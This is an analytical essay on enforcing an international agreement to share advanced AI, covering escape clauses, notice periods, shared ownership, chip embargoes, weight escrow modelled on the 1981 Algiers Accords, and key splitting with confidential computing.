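*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies escape clauses, which let a government temporarily suspend an obligation in return for a penalty agreed in advance. The model concerns trade, where a government may come under sudden pressure to protect an industry. Suppose a government would lose 25, in arbitrary units, by breaking an agreement for good. In a normal year it would gain 4 by cheating, so it complies. In a bad year it would gain 30, so it breaks the agreement and cooperation ends. Now add an escape clause with a penalty of 12. The government still complies in normal years, because 4 is less than 12, but in the bad year it accepts the penalty, protects its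 industry for a while and then resumes complying. With a penalty of 3 it would use the clause every year, and with a penalty of 35 it would never use it.

Such clauses also make an agreement easier to reach, because states know that the terms are not fixed for ever. Koremenos (2005) makes a similar argument about duration in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*. States may refuse to sign an agreement if they expect circumstances to change what they get from it, and an expiry date insures them against being stuck with a bad bargain. Consistent with this, the typical agreement in a random sample described by Koremenos (2020) in *The Continent of International Law* has a limited duration, as do more than 80% of those on economic matters.

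Uncertainty about AI is extreme, so the argument should apply fairly strongly. A treaty written today might set a computing threshold that better algorithms make useless, or give a veto to a government that later turns hostile. Forethought's plan allows for this by requiring a permanent agreement within a few years of AGI.

One weakness of the trade model for AI is that suspending sharing could do lasting damage, whereas most of the damage from a tariff ends when the government lifts it. If the leading state suspended sharing for a year and used its best models alone, it might gain such a large lead that it had no reason to return to the old terms. An escape clause would be safer for obligations that a state can make up later, such as payments, than for the partners' access to the newest model.

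### What a notice period is worth

One compromise is to allow exit but slow it down by requiring long notice and a vote in the legislature. Brexit is a fair test of how this works when the government obeys the law. In January 2017 the UK Supreme Court ruled that ministers needed Parliament's approval before giving notice to leave the European Union. Parliament gave it within about seven weeks. The notice period was meant to last two years but, with extensions, lasted nearly three. The vote barely delayed a policy that already had a majority, while the notice period delayed it much longer, partly because Britain wanted a deal before it left.

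A required vote constrains a leader more when the leader lacks a majority, since it can then block the exit altogether. A notice period helps only if something useful happens before it runs out. Twelve months' notice would delay an exit beyond an American president's term only if the president gave it in the final year. A president who gave notice in the first week, as Trump did under the Paris agreement, would be free to leave with three years left to serve. The notice period would have to be as long as the term itself to be sure of lasting until the next president, and few states would agree to that.

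AI could advance considerably during a twelve-month notice period. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By that estimate, the notice period is twice as long as the US lead. They also warn that once AI systems can do AI research themselves, substantially superhuman AI might follow within months or a few years. If automated research tripled the pace of progress, a year's notice would allow for three years of progress at the old rate.

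Whether this helps the partners depends on what they receive during the year. If they keep full access to new models, code and computing, faster progress makes the notice period more valuable, and they could use it to prepare to continue alone. If the leader stalls, as American officials have done with bodies the United States still legally belonged to, every month of notice leaves the partners further behind. Six months would hardly be enough to build a large data centre in any case, so partners without one could do little with the time except negotiate.

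The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It requires a state that wants to leave to spend the twelve-month notice period removing its large chip clusters from its territory or disabling them, under international supervision. A sharing agreement could similarly require the leading state to hand over a working copy of the latest model before its withdrawal took effect. That would strongly discourage leaving, and a future leader who respected the law might decide to stay. But the leading state would still have the chips and the model while it decided whether to comply. If a state keeps dangerous AI capabilities, the draft says other countries may sabotage or attack its facilities, which would be a desperate measure against a nuclear power.

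All of these rules depend on a leader who gives notice and then waits. None of the American withdrawals involved a seizure, so they are only indirect evidence of what would happen in one, but the Open Skies case shows that a president can set aside a statutory delay with only an opinion from his own lawyers. If a president sent soldiers into the data centres, the partners would have an excellent legal case, but his engineers would be training the next model while they argued it.

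## Shared ownership and mutual dependence

A government that ignores its own courts can still lose money, supplies and allies. Partners could try to make those losses large enough to deter it, either by owning part of the project or by controlling something it needs. The leader could still renege, but it would lose more by doing so.

### Foreign shareholders in the developer

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2025 that one or more ordinary companies should develop AGI and sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments. He calls this open global investment. The host government would regulate these companies but promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes on them or force foreigners to sell their shares.

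Many influential people would lose money if the government broke this promise, so they have a reason to defend it. Multinational companies take a similar precaution in countries with unreliable courts by bringing in prominent local families as co-investors when they build there. The plan also relies on property law, which has a long record, rather than on a new international body with none.

However, shared ownership can distribute a company's profits without sharing power over it. In Bostrom's illustration, one class of share carries a single vote and another carries 1,000. Suppose the founders own 1% of the company, all in the powerful class, and foreigners own the other 99% in the ordinary class. The foreigners would receive nearly all the profit, but the founders would have about 91% of the votes.

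Foreign shareholders would be safest against a successor who changes the policy but obeys the law. The US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, which could mean trillions of dollars for a leading AI developer. But a government can get much of what it wants without taking the company. In August 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue (Bauerle Danzman, 2026, *A Strategy of Extraction*). The government might similarly license an AGI developer only if the developer kept its best models for American customers. Foreigners would still own the same fraction of the company, and American shareholders might have little reason to object.

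Defence contractors protect themselves from this sort of pressure partly by spreading their factories across many congressional districts. Bostrom accepts that an AGI developer could be more exposed, because it would make enormous profits with few employees and voters might blame it for lost jobs. He suggests keeping some data centres and model weights abroad, so that a government that seized the company would not get everything.

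### What Forethought's votes permit

Under Forethought's plan, governments would own most of the project directly. Beyond the 52% for the United States, 15% for the other eight founders and 10% for countries in good standing, it would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals. If all the equity carried votes, the results would be:

| In favour | Share of votes | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority |
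|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | Passes | Fails |
| United States and the other founders | 67% | Passes | Passes |
| United States and everyone except the other founders | 85% | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | Fails | Fails |

The United States can therefore win any routine vote alone and block any major decision. The other eight founders cannot block anything with their 15% unless they find a little over 18 points elsewhere. Their real protection is the requirement that two thirds of the founders separately consent, since any four of the nine could withhold that consent. The draft treaty omits this requirement, which is a serious gap.

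Shares without votes make the partners' position worse. If companies and individuals, who cannot vote, bought all of the 23% on sale, only 77% of the equity would carry votes. The United States would hold 52 of those 77 points, or 67.5%, and could make major decisions alone. The 10% for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, since countries that have invested nothing have no seat on the board. In that case, the United States would have at least two thirds of the votes unless other countries bought more than 11 of the 23 points on sale. The drafters could fix this by requiring major decisions to have the support of two thirds of all equity, whether or not it carries votes.

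The draft treaty also treats enforcement and amendments as major decisions, so the United States could veto any penalty for its own breach. Barring an accused member from voting on its own case would help, because the partners could then reach the required two thirds of the remaining 48 points, or 32, without American consent. They would still need a way to make the penalty effective.

Equal ownership would leave each partner with more if cooperation ended. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the two governments merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and fund the merged lab well enough to keep it ahead of all others. Each country would get its own version of the model, and they would split the computing power for running it roughly equally. Without this split, an equal right to the model would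 mean little, because a country with 1/10,000 of the other's computing power could run only about 1/10,000 as many copies. The paper rejects a simple promise by each country to share its best models because a country could secretly develop a better model and share an inferior one.

If one country left a joint lab, the other would presumably keep a working model and about half the machines, so the departing country would gain less. But either government could still run a secret project of its own, and the plan would fail if that project overtook the joint lab.

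### How long a chip embargo would take to hurt

Partners could impose a penalty without a vote if they controlled supplies that the leader needed. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it relies on German firms for mirrors and lasers. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the advanced processors. But Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more willing to join, so the founders would not control the most important factories. Taiwan also relies on American support against China and would be reluctant to join an embargo on the United States.

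Withholding memory or finished processors would stall new data centres within months, once stocks ran out. Withholding lithography machines would take years to have its full effect, because factories could keep using the machines they had while they could get spare parts. China's experience suggests that such an embargo limits production without stopping it. According to the analyst Gregory Allen, cited in an issue brief from the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was selling fairly advanced chips by July 2022 without any EUV machines, but could make only tens of thousands of wafers a month instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned.

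An embargo also leaves the leader with every chip it has already installed. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American stock in October 2025 at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The other six G7 members had 79,000 combined, about one-fourteenth as many. If the American stock stayed at that level and the others doubled theirs every year, they would need nearly four years to catch up.

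Controls can work faster against a country that rents or imports much of its computing power. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, estimates the effect of tougher American enforcement against China, including an end to smuggling, unregulated remote access and licences for Nvidia's H200 chip. The American advantage in computing power would double in 2027, from 6 times the Chinese total to 12 times. By 2030 the advantage could be from 5 to 17 times, depending mostly on how quickly China expanded its own chip production. An embargo on the United States would probably take longer to hurt, because American companies already have so many chips at home.

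Washington could also retaliate. It claims authority over many foreign-made goods that contain American technology or come from factories with American equipment. Allen notes that the rules of December 2024 could cover all chip-making equipment made by any company in the world. If the Netherlands stopped ASML from supplying American factories, Washington might try to stop it from supplying anyone else. Both sides would then have fewer chips, which gives the partners another reason to hesitate.

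### Trade threats and collateral

China recently showed that a threat to supplies can restrain the United States. Three weeks before Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, China announced much wider export controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. *China's Turn to National Security Lawfare* (Rao, 2025) reports that the controls also covered some goods made abroad with Chinese technology. At the meeting, China agreed to pause the broadest controls, and the United States withdrew a new rule that would have extended its own export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

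The effect outlasted the meeting. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that by the end of the year, the Trump administration was holding back new export controls and sanctions over Chinese cyberespionage because it feared upsetting the truce. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) also attributes the decision to sell China better chips to fear of trade disruption. But the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips in November 2026, only days before Trump left to meet Xi again. Rhodium Group still expects fear of retaliation to keep Washington from enforcing its controls fully. China's leverage secured about a year of restraint on an issue much less important than sole control of AGI.

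A leader can also use trade threats to bring a rival into an agreement. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it would be left permanently in second place. They want the United States to be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual deal. If they are right about China, it would be hard to persuade China to accept Forethought's terms, because it could buy at most 23% of the equity, less than half the American share and too little to block a major decision.

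Partners could also restrict trade in steps to hold the leader to its promise. For example, they could delay a tenth of their memory chip shipments after the leader missed a delivery of computing time, and a quarter after it missed a second. Small restrictions cost the partners' own companies less than a full embargo, so the leader has more reason to believe the threat. They also let partners respond to evasion when no single breach is bad enough to justify an embargo.

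With collateral, the leader would deposit something valuable at the outset and forfeit it by reneging, so the partners would not have to impose a new penalty. The United States and Iran made such an arrangement in 1981, after the hostage crisis. It placed $1 billion of Iranian money in an account in the Netherlands, from which an international tribunal paid American claimants, and Iran promised to top up the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The account paid out a great deal, but Iran eventually stopped topping it up, so the money already deposited was much better security than the promise to add more.

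A deposit for an AI agreement would have to be very large. In the earlier example, the gain from reneging rises to 150 while the existing penalty stays at 20, so the deposit would have to be worth at least 130. Shares in the joint project would gain value as the leader's advantage grew, unlike cash, but a leader who seized the project could make them worthless. Data centres on the partners' territory might be the best collateral, since they would become more useful as models improved and the partners could keep them. But the leader would have to replace the chips every few years, and could stop doing so.

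Even a very large loss may not change a government's mind. In 2022 Western countries froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves, and Russia went on fighting in Ukraine. Russia had not pledged the money as collateral and may not have expected to lose it, so this is only weak evidence about deterrence.

### When the prize outgrows the penalty

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build artificial superintelligence, argues that no realistic commitment can change the relative payoffs when states believe their survival is at stake. A leader who expected sole control to make the country permanently safe might accept losing foreign investors, a deposit and several years of chip deliveries. Like Martin and Kelly, the paper argues that cooperation is more plausible if both sides fear the race itself, but this is little help to partners whose leader is confident of building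 superintelligence safely alone.

A leader planning to renege could also prepare for the penalty by stockpiling memory and spare parts and subsidising factories at home. Partners could not easily object, since a loyal leader might do the same in case of war or an earthquake. The partners' threats might speed up these preparations. Sun (2026), in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach*, argues that tighter American export controls strengthen China's drive for AI by deepening the dependence that motivates it. An American government under threat from its partners might react the same way.

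AI may then end the dependence. Advanced systems could help to design chips, build factories and get more from existing hardware. Forethought considers a scenario in which algorithms might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. If that happened, the leader would lose little by missing a delivery that would only have doubled its number of chips. Replacing ASML would probably take longer, because its machines contain about 100,000 parts from a large network of suppliers, but by then the leader might not need new machines urgently.

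The best reply to this objection is that partners should use their leverage early. Suppose that the leader would lose 120 from a cut-off in the first year, and that this loss shrinks by a third each year, while the gain from reneging starts at 10 and doubles every year. In the third year the leader would lose 53 by reneging and gain 40. In the fourth it would lose 36 and gain 80. The partners would have three years to exchange their leverage for something that lasts, such as domestic data centres and staff who know how to use them.

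Acting early is politically difficult because the first breaches may look trivial and the partners' companies will be making good money from the leader. Partners could prepare by passing laws that automatically suspend export licences when inspectors report a missed delivery. Partners may have the most influence before anyone signs. Forethought suggests that the other democracies form a coalition before they negotiate with Washington, and notes that their threats may not need to be very credible while they are asking for fairly little. The coalition could insist that the treaty include the founders' separate consent, and that the data centres outside the United States be running before the project's first large training run.

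## Model weights held in escrow

Partners whose threats to cut off supplies will weaken over time could instead ask the leading state to place a copy of its best model's weights in escrow at the outset. A third party, the custodian, would hold the copy where the leader could not reach it, and would have to give it to the partners once stated conditions were met. The leader would keep using its own copy. If it later broke its promise, the partners would receive a working model without first having to win a case in the leader's courts.

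### How companies do it with software

A bank that buys a program usually gets a version that runs, but not the source code, which programmers need to repair or change it. The source code is the supplier's trade secret, but if the supplier collapses, nobody can fix the bank's software without it. So the supplier leaves the code with an escrow agent. Under the standard contract of one agent, NCC, the customer gets the code if the supplier goes out of business, chooses to stop trading, fails to maintain the software as promised, or sells the rights to a company that does not take on the escrow agreement in time, according to the legal news service Out-Law. The last condition would be useful for AI too, since a government could move its project into a new agency and claim that the old promises do not bind that agency.

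Most other terms are open to bargaining. According to SCL's *Investing in business continuity* (2003), a guide for customers, suppliers tend to prefer updating the deposit no more than once a year and keeping a right to challenge any release. Customers do better with automatic updates, regular testing and a short deadline for release. The guide also recommends depositing the previous version, in case the newest has errors, and the programmers' names and contact details.

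Many deposits are unusable as submitted. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* reports that over 76% of the deposits sent to the company for analysis were incomplete. The true rate could be lower, because Iron Mountain sells this testing and customers may send it the deposits they already doubt. But most of these suppliers were probably just careless, whereas a state that wanted to stay ahead would have a motive to leave something out. In *Source Code Escrow*, Mezrich (2001) doubts that customers need escrow, partly because software has a short life and escrow agents seldom release deposits. Rare releases would be good news if the deposits were deterring breaches, but the short life is a more serious problem for AI.

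### The Algiers Accords

Software escrow relies on courts that both sides obey. The closest precedent between hostile governments may be the Algiers Accords of January 1981, which ended the Iran hostage crisis. Iran held 52 Americans, and President Carter had frozen billions of dollars of Iranian assets. Neither government would give up what it held before the other did, and they negotiated only through Algeria.

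The Government of Algeria's *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and its attached agreements set out the terms. The United States moved cash, securities and about 1.6 million ounces of gold to the Bank of England, which held them in the name of Algeria's central bank, the escrow agent. Once the Bank of England had $7.955 billion, Iran had to let the hostages leave. After the Algerian government certified that all 52 had left safely, its central bank would order the payments. Of the total, $3.667 billion went to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York to repay loans to Iran from banking syndicates with American members. Another $1.418 billion stayed in escrow to cover other bank debts and disputed sums, and Iran got the remaining $2.87 billion. This escrow was separate from the fund in the Netherlands that Iran later stopped topping up.

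Either government could cancel on 72 hours' notice. If Washington gave notice and the hostages got out within that time, Iran would still receive the money. Otherwise, the money would go back to the United States. Washington therefore could not take the money back while the hostages were on their way to the airport.

The exchange nearly stalled over the bank transfers. Mark Feldman, a State Department lawyer who helped draft the accords, recalls in ADST's *The Iran Hostage Crisis* (2022) that some of the codes on the overnight transfers failed, and that banks hesitated to move billions until Carter intervened. The money was in place before dawn on 20 January, according to Time's *Iran Hostages*, but Iran kept the planes on the ground until Ronald Reagan had taken office at noon.

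Iran gained nothing from this delay except Carter's humiliation, because the United States had given up control of the money but Iran had not yet received it. The condition for releasing it was also a single event that Algerian officials could see for themselves. Iran had some reason to trust the bank too, since it had loudly protested against the freeze, as Time reported.

The escrow also survived a change of president. The planes left after noon, so Reagan was already in office when Algeria certified their departure. Feldman recalls that Reagan's transition team asked whether he could lawfully reject the accords because Iran had obtained them under duress. But Reagan could not have recovered the money in London that day, because cancelling took 72 hours and any change to the escrow agreement needed the consent of all four signatories, including the central banks of Iran and Algeria. Iranian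 deposits still in American banks were less secure, because moving them required his government's cooperation. Reagan provided that cooperation and approved the accords in February.

Money that returned to American control caused a longer dispute. Iran had already paid some of the syndicate lenders, and the accords did not specify what should happen to the surplus. The Iran-US Claims Tribunal's *A15 doc 802-T-Award* (1986) records that by March 1986 the balance in New York had reached $485 million with interest, and the two governments were still arguing over it.

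### How a deposit of weights would work

The leading state would deposit the weights and everything another team would need to use them: the software that runs the model, the code and data for training it further, test results, and notes on the necessary hardware. The treaty should list these items, because a vague phrase like "the model and related materials" would allow the same gaps as in software escrow.

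The custodian would then have to confirm that the deposit was genuine. It could run the deposited model on its own computers and put the same thousands of unpublished questions to that model and the one the leader was using. If the answers matched closely, the two models were probably the same. The custodian could also record a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that partners could later check that they were getting the model it had tested.

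Confirming that the deposit is current is harder. The leader could deposit the model it sells to the public and keep a stronger one for itself, and no set of questions would reveal a model that the custodian did not know existed. Inspectors would need records of the leader's large training runs and some way to check them against its chips. The leader might also train the model to fail in particular circumstances. SCL suggests that customers ask for a warranty against a "time bomb" in source code. Programmers can read source code, but nobody can yet read a large model's weights in the same way.

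The treaty would also have to settle who could demand release of the weights. A partner that could demand it alone might invent a breach to get the model, but if every partner had to agree, the leader could block release by winning over just one. The treaty could instead let a majority of partners demand release, provided the custodian certified that the condition for it had been met.

The condition for release should be nearly as clear as an aircraft leaving Iranian airspace. Notice of withdrawal, a missed delivery of computing time or a refused inspection would qualify. "Bad faith" is too vague, because a leader who evaded the agreement by stalling could dispute the charge for years. A missed deposit should also trigger release, since otherwise a leader planning to renege could stop updating the model in escrow. The parties could also agree to release the weights when AI reaches a set milestone,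 even if no one has breached the agreement.

The leader would probably want time to challenge a release, because a government that has copied a model's weights can return the drive and keep a copy. By contrast, the Bank of England would have sent the money back if the Algiers deal had collapsed, and SCL notes that a software supplier may require the customer to return the source code once the supplier has remedied its breach. The leader will therefore insist on strong proof, while the partners will want speed, because the model loses value each month the dispute lasts.

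### How quickly a deposited model ages

Two measures give a rough idea of this loss. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. METR estimates the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that this length doubles about every 129 days, based on METR's fit as of October 2026. If both trends continued, a deposit would compare with the leader's newest model as follows.

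| Age of deposit | Points behind on Epoch AI's index | Length of task it could complete, relative to the newest model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.5 | 61% |
| 6 months | 7 | 38% |
| 12 months | 14 | 14% |

The last column is uncertain. METR's range for the doubling time is 104 to 158 days, which would put the twelve-month figure between 9% and 20%. The fit also leaves out the newest models, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) warns that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks.

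Partners can also use models whose weights anyone can download for free. The best of these have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so a deposit much older than four months might add little to what partners can already get. The average gap was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This is more than the table implies for four months, so the table may understate how far an old deposit lags behind the best closed models.

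A year-old model can still do everything it did when new and might run a tax office well, but its owner would be much less able to defend its networks against the newest model. Monthly deposits would keep the gap small, but would also give the leader twelve chances a year to withhold something. If AI research sped up threefold, a three-month-old deposit would be as outdated as a nine-month-old one is now.

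Even a current model is of limited use without chips. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and the European Union has 5%. If each devoted all its capacity to the same model, the European Union could run about one copy for every fifteen American ones. Partners would also need people who could build the next version. Having the programmers' contact details would be little help if their government had forbidden them to leave.

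### Who could hold the deposit

The Bank of England could do little with the Iranian gold it held in 1981, but a custodian with a working model and enough chips could become an AI power. Partners might therefore have one party hold the weights and another decide when to release them, much as Algeria certified the event that triggered the 1981 release while the bank held the assets.

A neutral state such as Switzerland could act quickly and protect the deposit from lawsuits. The treaty text published by the Dutch government provides a precedent, since it gave the Dutch banks managing the claims fund immunity from the courts of the contracting states. But a small state might give in if the leader threatened its trade, and it might struggle to keep out foreign intelligence services. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that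 preventing determined states from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. Few small governments have much experience of protecting anything so valuable.

An international body has no single government for the leader to threaten, but its board could deadlock, particularly if the leader had a seat on it. The leader might also stop paying its share of the costs. SCL's guide usefully suggests giving customers the right to pay the escrow agent themselves if the supplier does not.

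Several states could each hold a complete copy of the weights. This would give the best protection against a seizure, because soldiers who took over the leader's data centres could not recover copies held on other continents. But it would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from, and any government holding a copy could secretly use it.

### Theft and misuse

Theft is probably the strongest objection to escrow. Whoever holds a model's weights may be able to remove the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, as the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) points out. Stolen weights could therefore help someone build weapons even if the leader's own service was safe.

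Encrypting the weights would partly protect them from theft. The custodian would hold the encrypted file and someone else would hold the key, perhaps split among several countries, so a thief would need both. This complicates testing, because nobody can run a model while it is encrypted in this way. Inspectors from both sides could test the model in a sealed facility first, watch it being encrypted, and then record the encrypted file's fingerprint.

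Encryption protects the deposited weights only until they are released. Each partner would then have an unencrypted working copy to guard, and could remove the model's safeguards. The partners could promise not to remove them, but the leader would have as much reason to doubt that promise as the partners had to doubt the leader's.

### Insurance for partners, penalties for the leader

A deposit of weights mainly insures partners against being left with nothing. It deters the leader from reneging only by making sole control less valuable. In the earlier example, sharing was worth 150 to a leader far ahead, and reneging meant a loss of 20. If the partners received a current model from escrow and already had the chips and staff to improve it, going alone might be worth only 165 to the leader, or 145 after that loss, so the leader would stay. If they received a year-old model and had few chips,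 going alone might still be worth 280, or 260 after the loss, and the leader would leave.

Escrow can also serve as a penalty if the leader deposits something it would miss. *Demonstrating Restraint* considers this as a way for the United States to reassure its adversaries. If the custodian had to return the deposit on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then and break its word afterwards. A sum large enough to matter today might look trivial to a country made rich by AI, so the paper speculates about depositing things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. The United States might also use its new power to take the deposit back by force. The custodian could destroy the deposit at the first sign of aggression, so the United States would have to attack two targets at once.

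Having the custodian destroy the deposited weights would be a poor penalty of this kind, because the leader would still have its own copy. Chips would work better. The paper suggests housing many of them in a country over which the United States has little control, while Americans continue to use them remotely. The chips could stay there indefinitely because their owner could still use them. If the same country also held the encrypted weights and the leader broke the agreement, the leader would lose the chips and the partners would have somewhere to run the model.

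## Keys divided among several countries

A custodian who holds the only key to a deposit of model weights might use the model secretly or give up the key under pressure. Governments can avoid relying on one custodian by splitting the key into shares and dividing them among themselves, so that a minimum number of governments, the quorum, must cooperate before anyone can decrypt the weights. They could also split the key to the leading state's own copy. The leader would then need its partners' consent to use its best model, which would constrain it much more than knowing that they also have a copy.

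### How to split a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is the number 11, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, here 5, and calculates points on the line 11 + 5x. The dealer works modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17.

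| Country | x | 11 + 5x | Share (modulo 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 2 | 21 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 26 | 9 |

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0, which nobody receives. If A and B compare shares, the line goes from 16 to 4 in one step, a change of −12, which equals 5 modulo 17. They subtract this slope from A's share to get the secret, 16 − 5 = 11. The shares of A and C differ by −7, or 10 modulo 17, over two steps, so A and C also get a slope of 5 and a secret of 11. B and C would get the same answer.

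On its own, Country A knows only that the line passes through 16 at x = 1. A secret of 3 would fit with a slope of 13, and a secret of 12 with a slope of 4. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so A has learned nothing about the secret, however fast its computers are.

For a quorum of k members, the dealer uses a curve with k − 1 random coefficients instead of a line with one. Each share is as long as the secret, so nine shares of a one-terabyte model would take up a terabyte each. Encrypting the weights with an ordinary 32-byte key and splitting only the key is more practical. Copies of the encrypted file can then be stored in several countries.

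The dealer is a weak point because it creates the key and could keep a copy. Members can avoid this by creating the key together. *HE-OFT* (2026), a paper on training models jointly with private data, uses a scheme in which members combine their contributions into a shared public encryption key, and nobody ever assembles the secret decryption key.

### Six of nine founders

Forethought's proposal requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to decrypt the weights. Each founder counts equally for this purpose, whatever its share of the votes.

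The United States would need five partners to decrypt, so even with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, it would have to persuade one of the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany. Any four founders could block decryption by refusing.

But any six of the other eight could decrypt the weights without the United States. Forethought's voting rules would forbid them to release the weights without two thirds of the votes, but the key would still work without that approval. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, so the partners could also run the model if an American president walked out. This makes the clause a better commitment device, but it is probably also the part Washington would dislike most.

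Shamir's method allows a compromise, because senior members can hold extra shares. For example, the United States could hold four shares and the other eight founders one each, with a quorum of nine out of twelve. The United States would then need five partners to decrypt the weights, and if it left, the other founders would be one share short of decrypting them.

### Running a model means decrypting it

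Splitting the key protects the weights only while they are stored. Before anyone can run the model in the ordinary way, the quorum must decrypt the weights, and whoever operates the machines may then be able to copy them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, note that on ordinary machines anyone with enough control over the system can read the weights while the model runs. An operator who has copied the weights once no longer needs the key.

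Shamir's own example avoids most of this risk. A company's cheque-signing machine assembles the key from three executives' cards, signs the cheque and then destroys its copy of the key. The executives have to trust the machine only briefly, whereas a popular AI model might stay decrypted on thousands of chips for months.

Splitting the key also doesn't protect copies of the weights made before the split. Training produces unencrypted weights, and engineers regularly save intermediate versions in case the run crashes. If an American company trained the model before the treaty, the partners could watch it delete every backup they knew about and still miss one. The clause would therefore work best for models that the joint project trained from scratch under the partners' supervision, and least well for the model the leading state already had when it signed.

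### Sealed hardware

Confidential computing tries to hide the weights from the operator even while the model runs. The processor isolates the program from the rest of the machine and encrypts the data that passes between chips. It also signs a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software it has loaded. Six governments could check this statement and then send their shares of the key to the isolated program, which would combine them and decrypt the weights.

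Confidential computing now causes little slowdown. In tests on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips, Asad and Grunseid found that it slowed well-configured models by about 1–3% and training by 10–13%. The largest model they tested had 397 billion weights. Frontier training runs use thousands of machines, but the tests did not measure traffic between machines, which Asad and Grunseid expect to be harder to protect with so little slowdown. They also assumed that the system was secure.

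The security of sealed hardware against a determined government is doubtful. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, list side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing, among its known weaknesses. They also note that customers need the operator's cooperation to switch on the protection or check it. Partners could withhold their key shares until the operator cooperates, but the statement they would check to confirm that the machine is sealed depends on keys from the manufacturers, Intel and Nvidia. Washington might order these American companies to vouch for a machine that was not sealed.

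Published accounts differ on whether Nvidia's newest chips encrypt their main memory. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the Blackwell generation does, while the earlier H100 did not. According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights are unencrypted in memory on both generations, behind controls on who may read them. Such controls may be enough against a dishonest cloud company, but a government that holds the chips and has a good laboratory is a more serious threat.

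Experience with shared control of this kind is limited. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Safety Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which builds privacy software. The three organisations put a model and a set of biology questions in a sealed environment, so the institute could test the model without seeing its weights or showing Anthropic the questions. The test worked and took under two hours. But the model was GPT-2, which was already public, so nobody had much reason to attack the system.

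### Computing without decrypting

Cryptography can make it possible to run a model without trusting the hardware. In joint computation, several parties hold shares of the weights and of the user's question. To add two secret numbers, each party adds its own shares. To multiply them, the parties usually have to exchange messages, and a language model does an enormous number of multiplications.

According to Zhou and colleagues, the first system to run a model with 7 billion weights in this way took about five minutes per token (a word or part of one). If the time grew in proportion to the model's size, a trillion-weight model would need about twelve hours per token, and a hundred-token answer would take seven weeks. The security of such systems is also often conditional. In *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025), nobody learns the weights or the question as long as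 all the parties follow the protocol, but a government that had decided to renege might not follow it.

Homomorphic encryption lets one computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8 billion weights took 25 seconds on eight H100 chips just to read a 128-token prompt. Writing is slower. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) reports 544 seconds per token on one H100 with the smallest GPT-2, which is thousands of times smaller than a frontier model. The paper's improvements cut this from 4,715 seconds, so progress is fast, but the method is still far too slow for frontier models. Memory is another obstacle. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that the encoded weights of BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018, take up over 700 gigabytes when it processes 2,048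 tokens.

These systems also hide the user's question from the operator, who can still see the weights. Partners would need to hide the weights from the operator. In principle, they could encrypt the weights under a shared key and have a quorum decrypt each answer. The partners could then stop the model by declining to decrypt any more answers. No one can do this at frontier scale in 2026.

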